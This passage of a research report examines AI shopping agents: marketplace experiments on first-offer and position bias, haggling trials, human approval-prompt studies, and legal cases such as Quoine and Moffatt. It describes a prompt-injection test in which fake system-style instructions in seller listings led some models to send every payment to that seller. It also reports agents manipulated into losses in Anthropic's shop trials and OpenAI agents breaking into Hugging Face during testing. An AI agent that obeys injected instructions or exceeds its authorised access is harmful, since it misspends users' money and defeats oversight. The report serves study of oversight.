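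The American Arbitration Association advertises that its AI system makes decisions 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper. Akin's *International Arbitration* reports that the association also projects an award in 30 to 45 days instead of the usual 60 to 75, which would be a much bigger saving of time. Neither estimate came from completed cases. Quinn Emanuel (2026) reports that the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. The ordinary procedure, which also has no hearing, is already far faster than the 41 weeks an English small claim takes to reach trial, so leaving out the hearing may save more time than the AI does.

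Putting a dispute process online does not help if one side can ignore it. The European Union closed its platform for online shopping disputes in July 2025. Most sellers never replied, so the platform had led to only about 200 cases a year across the bloc. By contrast, eBay can take the money from the seller, and the tribunal in British Columbia can make an order that a court will enforce.

### Harms that never become cases

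All these statistics start with a complaint, so they miss problems that nobody reports. In a 2021 analysis of survey data, the economist Keith Anderson found that only 4.8% of American victims of mass-market consumer fraud had complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. The share is probably lower for losses as small as the AA's £3 fee, and lowest for people who never realise that their agent chose badly. A fall in complaints to an agency may mean that the firms it oversees are behaving better or that its forms have become harder to use.

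Court records also omit firms that behave well because they fear a lawsuit, so they cannot show whether slow rulings still deter misconduct. The CMA's fine on the AA could have its greatest effect on the booking pages of companies the CMA never investigates. Researchers would have to compare those pages before and after April 2026 to find out.

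## What controlled experiments show about AI buyers and human supervisors

Experiments can reveal bad purchases that buyers never notice, because the researchers know which offer was best and can check whether the agent took it. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as the order in which offers arrive, to identify causes that real prices don't reveal. But experiments are less realistic, because the goods and money are usually imaginary and AI companies replace the tested models within months.

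If agents buy badly, the obvious safeguard is a person who approves each purchase. Other experiments test how well people do that job.

### An advantage for the fastest seller

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, built an artificial market in which AI agents did both the buying and the selling. Most of the team worked at Microsoft. Each buying agent represented a customer who wanted something specific, such as a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. The agent could search a directory, message businesses, receive priced offers and pay. It did not know which restaurants had live music or what they charged, so it had to ask. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers also built a market for contractors. They ran each experiment five times.

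To the customer, a purchase that met every requirement was worth twice the items' usual price, and one that missed any requirement was worth nothing. A customer who paid $10 for flautas that usually cost $11 gained $12 if the meal met every requirement and lost $10 if the restaurant had no live music.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Even with an ordinary keyword search, the leading models of 2025 did better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu.

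But the agents hardly compared offers. They accepted the first one they received between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some tests. Bansal and colleagues conclude that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 had a weaker preference for the first offer in the contractor market, though, choosing it 60% of the time and the third offer 13%.

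These rates do not measure how much the customers lost, since a customer loses nothing when an agent takes the first of several equally good offers. A test with longer lists of search results gives better evidence. When the list grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, even though more choice should help a buyer. The researchers suspect that the agents accepted early offers from unsuitable businesses.

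A restaurant in such a market would gain more from a faster computer server than from a better cook. Stock exchanges have the same problem, and the batch auctions that Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed for them might work here too. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute, then deliver them together in random order. The delay would matter little to a buyer who will wait days for a parcel.

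The researchers also let some businesses cheat in their descriptions, using fake awards, invented customer reviews, false warnings about food poisoning at other restaurants, or text that imitated system instructions and ordered agents to buy only from that business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these tricks. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted them but sometimes followed the most forceful fake instructions. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that issued the instructions. Newer and larger models resisted manipulation better, but every model tended to take the first offer.

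### Position, labels and price

Sellers can influence agents without lying to them. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displays eight products in two rows of four. They used real Amazon listings in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines, and created 500 versions of the page for each category, randomizing the products' positions, labels, prices and ratings. Because positions were random, a product's quality cannot explain why agents chose it more often in one place than in another.

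Claude Sonnet 4 chose a product about five times as often when it appeared in the middle of the top row as when it appeared in the bottom right corner. GPT-4.1 favoured products in the left-hand column, and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose products further to the right. An "Overall Pick" label raised the share of the time a product was chosen from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it to 8% or 9%.

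The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, which makes it possible to express the effect of position in money. In this model, a product in the top row can cost *m* times as much as an identical product in the bottom row and still sell equally well, where

*m* = exp(*β*ʳᵒʷ / |*β*ᵖʳⁱᶜᵉ|)

Here *β*ʳᵒʷ measures how strongly the agent favours the top row, and *β*ᵖʳⁱᶜᵉ measures how strongly it reacts to a proportional change in price. For Claude Sonnet 4 the estimates were 1.224 and −1.623, so *m* is about 2.1. For GPT-4.1 *m* is about 1.9, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash about 1.2. A top-row seller could therefore charge Claude's users roughly double.

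Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced their position bias. The bias also remained when they received product data as a plain list, as they would through a commerce protocol, instead of a web page.

The newest models in the study almost always obeyed explicit instructions about budget, colour or brand, but they made mistakes on choices the instructions left open. When one product was slightly cheaper than otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 failed to choose it about 9% of the time. Signed mandates like those in AP2 would not catch this error, because every product on the page may satisfy the conditions the customer signed.

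A second AI agent, working for a seller, also rewrote product descriptions to appeal to the buying agents, without inventing any features. A single rewrite raised a product's share of sales by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites had no clear effect, but a quarter brought large gains.

These biases can change without warning. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. If millions of people shopped with the same agent, an update like this would redirect their spending overnight, even though their own preferences had not changed.

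### Agents that haggle

Prices in the mock shop were fixed, but in *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine models bargained over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and homes. Each model played both buyer and seller against every other model, with five budgets for the buyer. The buyer had instructions to get the lowest price and refuse any deal above its budget.

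Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, went over budget in 11.8% of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3%. The other seven models did so in 0.4% to 4.8% of cases. All of these overruns happened when the budget was below the retail price. An exposure cap in the payment system would have blocked all of them.

Agents with generous budgets lost money in a different way. Some told the seller how much they could spend, and a few then paid more than the retail price. Agents also won smaller discounts when they had more money, with a gap of nearly nine percentage points between the extremes. Part of that gap may exist because a buyer who can't afford the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, customers may do better to set a spending limit with the payment firm and not tell the agent, though an agent that doesn't know the limit may waste time on goods its owner can't afford.

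Zhu and colleagues found that weaker AI models got worse prices than a stronger model did against the same opponent. For each pairing they examined, they compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal. When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest models in the study, was the seller, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 would have paid. Weaker sellers did worse. When DeepSeek-R1 was the buyer, they earned 7% to 14% less than it earned when selling to itself. The models are now old and the sales were imaginary, but a later trial with real goods found a similar pattern.

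Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in December 2025 for 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco. Each employee received $100 to spend and was interviewed by Claude about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking anyone for approval. In the market whose deals were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings to exchange.

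Anthropic secretly ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was only $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no significant difference.

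People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus scored 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. A larger survey might detect some dissatisfaction, but these participants saw the results of all four markets side by side. An ordinary shopper who sees only one result has no reason to complain about overpaying by $2.45.

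### Claude as a shopkeeper

Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs have also let Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's offices. In the first trial, in 2025, employees talked the agent into selling tungsten cubes at a loss. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin mostly disappeared in a second phase, which used newer models and better tools. One of the most useful changes was a simple procedure requiring the agent to research costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

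Anthropic had less success when it gave the shopkeeper a manager, a second AI agent with the title of chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Neither agent saw a problem with a contract to buy onions at a fixed price in January until an employee pointed out that American law bans onion futures. Both agents used the same model and, Anthropic concluded, shared many of its blind spots. This supports Kolt's warning that an AI supervisor may fail in the same ways as the agent it watches.

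Anthropic then invited journalists at the Wall Street Journal to test the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The journalists were trying to exploit the system, so the loss does not show how much it would lose in an ordinary week. The shop trials had no control group, and Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions together. The trials show what kinds of failure can occur, but not how common each one is or which change prevented it.

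### Newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now outdated, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the first-offer test on models current in late 2026. Several newer studies examine related biases.

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) asked 28 models to make 3,600 choices among real New York hotels, presenting each choice twice with the order reversed. Five small or weak models picked the first hotel at least 88% of the time, regardless of the hotels' features. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, took those features into account. This suggests that capable models are less easily swayed by the order of a list, but the models saw all the hotels at once and never had to wait for a better offer.

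Two other studies found that being first still matters. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports that AI shoppers strongly favour the options they see first. In a trading experiment, *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that the first price offered influenced later offers on both sides of the market, even though agents on the other side were free to ignore it.

Capable models can also make different purchases when given the same options. GPT-5.4 booked hotel rooms at an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini, a small Microsoft model, averaged $393. GPT-5.4 would pay up to $107 more a night for an extra point on a ten-point review scale, while GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in the same family, would pay up to $500 more. If an agent's provider switched to a cheaper model, travellers could end up in more expensive hotels, with nothing on the booking that looked like a mistake.

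### How attention fades

Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how well people watch over machines. Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jump that was twice as long as usual. They missed about 16% of these jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter after that.

People also rely too much on automated help, a tendency called automation bias. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that was visible on their instruments, these participants responded only 59% of the time, compared with 97% for participants without the aid.

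An approval prompt differs from both tasks because it interrupts people and requires an answer, which they may give out of habit. In 2013 Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt examined more than 25 million security warnings in web browsers. People dismissed fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malicious software but 70% of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections. People evidently do not ignore every warning, and a warning's design and frequency may both affect whether they heed it.

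Most evidence on how people approve AI agents' actions comes from programmers, who have used agents longest. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that damaged users' files. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear. The study included only cases of damage, so it cannot show how often people approve carelessly without harm.

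*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust. This matters for shopping because a company might treat a long run of approvals as a reason to stop asking for them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, responding to an American government consultation, both identified approval fatigue as a core weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person.

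### Trials of approval prompts

The information shown in an approval prompt makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject 12 requests from an AI agent. Half the requests broke a limit the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file containing the full invoices.

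With a conventional prompt, people approved 55% of the forbidden requests. The approval rate fell to 43% when the prompt gave the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also included the user's original instruction and a log of what the agent had done. People approved 24% with a fourth version, which contained the same facts as the log but summarised the consequence in a sentence or two. The difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each.

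The better prompts took more time and effort. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best one, and approval of legitimate requests fell from 92% to 86%. The trial may also overstate how careful people are in practice. Half of the requests were bad, so the volunteers had much more reason to look closely than someone whose agent is right 99 times out of 100.

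*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared designs that required different numbers of approvals. In August 2026, 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

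One group approved or rejected every action. For the second group, an AI model allowed eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to participants, including all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, including spending money.

| Design | People | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Approved the lounge pass when asked |
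|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 34 | 18 | 60% | 32% |
| An AI model screens actions first | 44 | 10 | 54% | 39% |
| The user sets rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 61% |

Showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. Those who saw all 18 blocked slightly more unrequested actions than those who saw ten. But answering 18 prompts took less than two and a half minutes, which is probably too short to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence of how people would handle hundreds.

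The people who set rules did worst, mainly because they avoided firm ones. For spending, 31 of the 35 chose "ask". When the agent asked, they approved most of the unrequested actions, and they had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead in this group. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the risk.

That comparison calls for some caution because Yan recruited extra people for the rules group after the random assignment had ended, and anyone who chose "never" did not see the prompts in question. The money was also imaginary, and some travellers might want a lounge pass. Even so, the first group clearly did not treat confirmation as a formality, since it approved 94% of the necessary actions but only 40% of the others.

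The timing of approvals matters too. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people supervised agents on three tasks, including filling an online shopping basket. They checked the work either only at the end or also at intermediate points, which a mathematical model had selected to save time.

The shopping task had eight steps, and each took the agent about 20 seconds. If the agent makes a mistake at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. A check after step 4 reduces this to three steps and 60 seconds. But if the mistake comes at step 7, the user finds nothing at the earlier check, which only adds work.

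Intermediate checks shortened the average task by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They cut task time by about 29% when the mistake came early but increased it by 4.5% when the mistake came late. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred having the checks. Participants wanted the fewest checks on tasks that seemed trivial, such as buying groceries, even though agents often get these wrong. The trial measured time, not money lost, but it suggests that a check is most useful soon after the agent interprets the request.

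### Few prompts or many

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues against frequent confirmation by comparing two systems. One refers five actions a day to a person, who reads each carefully. The other refers 500, which is nominally more oversight, but by the three-hundredth the person clicks "approve" without reading, so a harmful request gets through.

Confirming every purchase can prevent less loss than confirming only the large ones if the buyer becomes less careful. How much less careful the buyer must become depends on how the money is spread across purchases. Suppose an agent makes 95 purchases of $20 and five of $500, and each is equally likely to be wrong. The five large purchases account for 57% of the money at risk. If the buyer confirms only those and catches 60% of the errors, similar to the share of unrequested actions that Yan's first group blocked, confirmation prevents 34%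 of the expected loss. Confirming all 100 purchases would prevent 60% if the buyer stayed equally careful. It would be worse than confirming five only if the buyer caught fewer than 34% of the errors.

Nobody seems to have measured whether it falls that far among shoppers. The trials so far lasted minutes, used pretend money and contained many more errors than a good agent would make. A proper test would follow real purchases for weeks, plant rare mistakes among them and vary the number of prompts from person to person. The answer may also depend on why the buyer uses an agent, since someone who wants to save time is unlikely to read 100 prompts carefully.

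Asking people to confirm a few purchases could still catch obvious errors. In Anthropic's market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to one he already had, and he would surely have rejected it if asked. But if the prompt shows only the chosen product and its price, the person cannot tell from it that a better offer arrived a second later, that the seller paid for a place in the top row, or that a stronger model would have bargained the price down. The prompt could also show the next-best offer, though none of these trials tested whether that would help people choose better.

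## What court rulings and enforcement show about existing law

Contract law depends on what the parties intended and knew, which is hard to establish when two programs made the contract and no person saw it. Courts have addressed this problem most fully in a Singapore case in which trading software exchanged cryptocurrency overnight at about 250 times the market price.

### Thirteen trades overnight

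The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) traces the disputed trades to a password change. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update its own trading program to match. The program could no longer read prices from other exchanges, so it stopped offering to trade ether for bitcoin. Over the next six days, traders used up most of the remaining offers.

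On 19 April the exchange's risk software flagged two customers who had borrowed ether as possibly unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them, taking the cheapest offers first, until the cheapest ones left were from B2C2, a trading firm. B2C2's software normally based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. If there were too few orders, it used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had included the fallback so that the program would never stop for lack of data, and had picked a figure he thought low enough not to set off the exchange's circuit breaker.

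In 13 trades, the two customers paid about 3,093 bitcoin, then worth roughly $3.7 million, for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. They did not have that much bitcoin, so their balances went negative. At 6:15 the next morning, Boonen emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back, and B2C2 sued.

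### Whose knowledge counts when programs make a contract

Quoine's terms stated that a filled order was irreversible. A risk statement on its website warned that Quoine might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that Quoine had not given customers enough notice to make this part of the contract. Quoine's main remaining defence was that the trades were based on a mistake.

A court may release someone from a contract if they made a mistake about a basic term, such as the price, and the other side knew of the mistake. In a Singapore case, an online shop listed laser printers worth S$3,854 for S$66, and six people ordered more than 1,600 of them. The shop did not have to deliver because the buyers knew the price was wrong.

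Nobody at B2C2 knew about its trades until they were over. B2C2's software was deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, so the court looked at what its programmer, Boonen, knew from when he wrote the code until the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he meant to profit from this. The trial judge had found that Boonen thought such trades unlikely and mainly wanted to keep the software running and protect the firm. By four votes to one, the appeal court held that the trades were valid and that Quoine had broken its contract by reversing them. It rejected B2C2's claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust.

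The majority also thought that the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake. Both programs had worked as written, so neither had entered a wrong price. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which was not a term of their contract with B2C2.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades, and Boonen's email showed what that was. Mance objected that the majority's test required Boonen to have known in advance that only an error could lead to a trade at that price. Computers, he wrote, are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have let courts undo such trades if this did not harm anyone else who had relied on them. That condition matters at machine speed because B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades.

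The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without reserving a right to review the results, so a court should not give them that right afterwards. This is reasonable for professional traders, who can negotiate terms or avoid an exchange whose terms they dislike, but less persuasive for shoppers, who accept standard terms they have not read.

### Nearly three years to a final ruling

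In *B2C2 Ltd v Quoine Pte Ltd* (2017), the Singapore International Commercial Court refused in December 2017 to decide the case without a trial. The appeal judgment came on 24 February 2020, two years and ten months after the trades. Even that ruling settled only who was liable and left the amount of damages for later.

The delay affected the remedy. B2C2 wanted the bitcoin itself, but the trial judge refused in 2019 because the price had risen so much that handing it over would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. By the appeal ruling, the bitcoin was worth about $30 million.

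However, the exchange could correct the error faster than the court. Quoine reversed the trades within a day, and a properly notified contract term, like the American stock exchanges' rules for erroneous trades, could have made this lawful.

The court did not have to decide how to assess knowledge when a transaction is made by an agent based on a language model. Such agents may respond differently to the same input, and their developers often cannot predict what they will do, so examining what the programmer knew may reveal little. The trial judge expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Suppose an agent finds a $5,000 television listed for $50, records in its log that the price is probably a mistake, and buys it anyway. The shop would have written evidence that the software had identified the error, but a court would still have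 to decide whether that means the buyer knew about it.

### A chatbot's promise

The best-known ruling on a consumer and a company's AI concerns a much smaller sum. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and that day Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction six days after the chat. Air Canada refused because its actual policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not allow claims after travel.

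Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Fifteen months after the chat, the tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

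The legal scholar Steve Hedley described *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* to colleagues as "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis (Hedley, 2024). The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts. Air Canada also defended itself badly, relying on its contract terms without producing them and giving no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been. A better-prepared company might raise harder questions, such as whether a warning next to the chat window would protect it.

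Moffatt had read the chatbot's answer himself, acted on it and kept a screenshot. If a customer's AI agent had asked the question and booked the flights, no human would have relied on the answer. A court could treat the agent's reliance as the customer's own, but the tribunal in *Moffatt* did not decide this.

In February 2023, nearly three months after the chat, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The ruling awarded nothing to any other customers who had received the same answer, and they would have had to bring their own claims.

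### Statutes written for software that makes contracts

American law dealt with contracts between programs long before language models. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute that the Uniform Law Commission drafted for states to adopt, calls a program an "electronic agent" if someone uses it to start or answer a transaction without human review. Under the act, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what they were doing or saw the terms. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* notes that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted the act. A federal statute provides that a contract is not invalid just because an electronic agent helped to make it, as long as the law attributes the agent's action to the person the contract would bind.

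The act also has a rule for errors. *Effect of change or error*, the Arizona Legislature's version, lets a person undo the effect of an error made while dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The person must promptly tell the other side on learning of the error, return what they received or follow reasonable instructions for dealing with it, and not have used or benefited from it. Sellers cannot remove this right through their standard terms; the District of Columbia's version, reproduced on Justia, bars the parties from changing it by agreement.

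The duty to notify the other side starts only when the buyer learns of the error. For buyers who do not watch their agents, this works better than the European withdrawal period, which starts on delivery.

Suppose a person tells an agent to buy one pair of shoes for under $100. The agent orders a pair for $95, but the shop's confirmation is slow to arrive, so the agent treats the order as failed and places it four more times. The buyer receives five pairs and pays $475.

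The first difficulty is that the rule covers errors "made by the individual", but here the buyer's instruction was correct and the software made the mistake. Read literally, the rule does not apply. The buyer could argue that the agent is only a tool, so its errors count as the buyer's own, just as its orders do. No court seems to have decided this question.

If the buyer wins that argument, the shop can respond that it offered a chance to correct the error. Under a commerce protocol, its system may have returned a priced basket each time and waited for the agent to accept it. The buyer could reply that this safeguard is meant for a person who might notice five identical orders. The act does not settle whether a check that only software sees is enough.

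A buyer who overcomes both objections must still contact the shop promptly and return the four extra pairs unworn. The shop must then refund $380. By contrast, the rule clearly helps someone who types a 5 instead of a 1 into the shop's own chatbot, if the chatbot places the order without showing a summary first.

If the error rule does not apply, the buyer can still rely on the shop's returns policy or the general law of mistake. American courts may release someone from a contract if the other side had reason to know about the mistake. Five identical orders within a few minutes are suspicious, but only the shop's software processed them, so a court would face much the same question as in *Quoine*.

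The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) has drafted a newer model law for countries to adopt, the *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024). It covers the use of AI in international contracts and transactions between machines (UN Information Service, 2024). If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions, that procedure applies. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take that action, even if the result was unexpected.

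A separate article of the model law, on unexpected actions, limits this. The other party may not rely on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. This is closer to Mance's dissent in *Quoine* than to the majority's test, because it depends on the circumstances of the action and not only on what a programmer foresaw. A shop would have trouble enforcing an order for 5,000 pairs of shoes from a household's agent, but an order for one unsuitable pair would stand because nothing about it would look strange to the shop. The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it.

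### What the FTC says and what it has done

Regulators have taken much the same position as the tribunal in *Moffatt*. On 25 September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said at a Reuters event that companies should not escape liability by describing their agents as if they were people. Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* reports that he compared agents to tools, saying that when a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that "audit trails tell the real story", which suggests that companies will need records of what they allowed their agents to do. He thought legislators should consider new laws only if existing ones proved insufficient.

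The comparison works well for an agent that follows a company's instructions, but less well for one that does something nobody asked for, which is the usual problem with a bad purchase. Some laws also depend on intent, and Paul Ohm, a law professor, told a Senate hearing that this makes American hacking laws badly suited to agents. But the FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices without proving that a company meant to cause harm.

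Ferguson was more cautious in 2024, when he opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that the agency should not penalise a developer for what others might do with a general-purpose tool. Under his leadership, the FTC later cancelled its order against the company. Mondaq's *FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence and Enforcement* found no new FTC actions against AI companies over what their products could do.

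During cybersecurity testing, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A senior FTC official later confirmed, on 30 September 2026, that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers over risks to consumers. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* calls this the first official American enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) then reported that the agency had sent formal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026).

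The investigation concerns what agents did as well as what companies claimed about them, but it has produced no findings and focuses on security rather than shopping. By early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have brought a case over a purchase or contract made by an AI agent. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* points out that the agency's earlier AI work largely concerned deceptive claims about what products could do. There are exceptions involving other kinds of automated systems. In 2023, for example, the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the company accepted a five-year ban on using the technology.

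In 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement saying that a company may be deceiving consumers if it secretly steers an AI system's answers towards goals that users would not expect. This might cover a shopping agent that quietly favours its provider's partners. But the FTC's announcement focuses on ideological goals, so it is unclear whether the agency would use the policy against commercial steering.

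### British guidance for businesses

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. This applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent (Taylor Wessing, 2026), so a shop whose agent overcharges a customer cannot send that customer to its software supplier. The CMA also advises businesses to train and test their agents, check the results, and act quickly when something goes wrong, particularly if an agent deals with large numbers of people.

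The CMA's guidance on AI agents is not legally binding, but the consumer law behind it is, according to RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. Ashurst's *Free agent?* reports that the CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

The guidance is for businesses whose agents deal with customers, such as a shop whose agent handles refunds. If a customer's own agent chooses badly from an honest shop, the shop has broken no rule. But the company that provides the agent owes duties to its own customers. In Britain, a firm that sells a service to consumers must provide it with reasonable care and skill. Courts have not yet decided how much care a shopping agent's provider must take, or whether the same rule covers an agent offered free of charge.

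### From one dispute to thousands

In both *Quoine* and *Moffatt*, judges held a company responsible rather than treating the software as a separate wrongdoer. This is evidence against the fear that nobody will be liable when a machine acts. But neither case involved a software agent choosing purchases for a consumer, and two rulings are too few to show how courts will usually decide.

B2C2 and Moffatt are unusual because they reached a ruling. B2C2 had millions of dollars at stake, and Moffatt pursued a small claim for over a year. George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in 1984 that people settle when both sides can predict the result, so the cases that go to judgment tend to be the uncertain ones. A company that knows it is clearly at fault will probably pay quietly, and a customer who never notices the error will not complain. Neither produces a ruling, so even a long list of judgments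 would not show what share of victims recover their money.

A single ruling can still help many people. The court in *Quoine* ruled on 13 trades together because the same code and fault lay behind all of them. If a faulty update made thousands of shopping agents order duplicates, one appeal court could settle who was liable for every order. Individual questions would remain, such as what each buyer had asked for and whether they had used the goods.

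Those questions could overwhelm a tribunal that hears one person's claim at a time. In the earlier faulty-update example, 2,500 people each lost $200. If they all went to the tribunal that heard Moffatt's claim, their cases would equal a large share of its normal yearly caseload. Most would probably not bother, since Moffatt had to pay C$125 in fees up front and recovered them later. The company would then pay for only a small part of the harm, and Shavell's conditions for deterrence would not be met even though the law favored the buyers.

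Public enforcement handles such losses better, and the FTC has dealt with a similar problem. In the early 2010s, children playing games on phones and tablets spent real money without their parents' approval. Apple and Google settled with the FTC in 2014, but Amazon fought the case. A federal court ruled in 2016 that Amazon had billed parents without their informed consent, and in 2017 Amazon began offering refunds on more than $70 million of purchases. As with agents, the account holders had not seen each purchase, and most of the losses were too small to sue over. Existing law was enough to get the money back, but some parents waited more than five years. The comparison is weaker if the user has given an agent a budget, because the company can argue that the user agreed to any purchase within it.

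Unwanted phone calls show that automated misconduct can persist despite enforcement when it is cheap and widespread. The FTC (2026) told the Senate that it had filed 175 cases against 575 companies and 449 individuals over unwanted or deceptive sales calls. It still received more than 2.6 million complaints about unwanted calls in the 2025 financial year, including nearly 1.1 million about robocalls, which play a recorded message. There might have been far more without those cases. But a few cases against the companies behind the most popular shopping agents could have much more effect, because those companies are large and well known, while many illegal callers are abroad or hard to identify.

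## Designs proposed for overseeing AI agents

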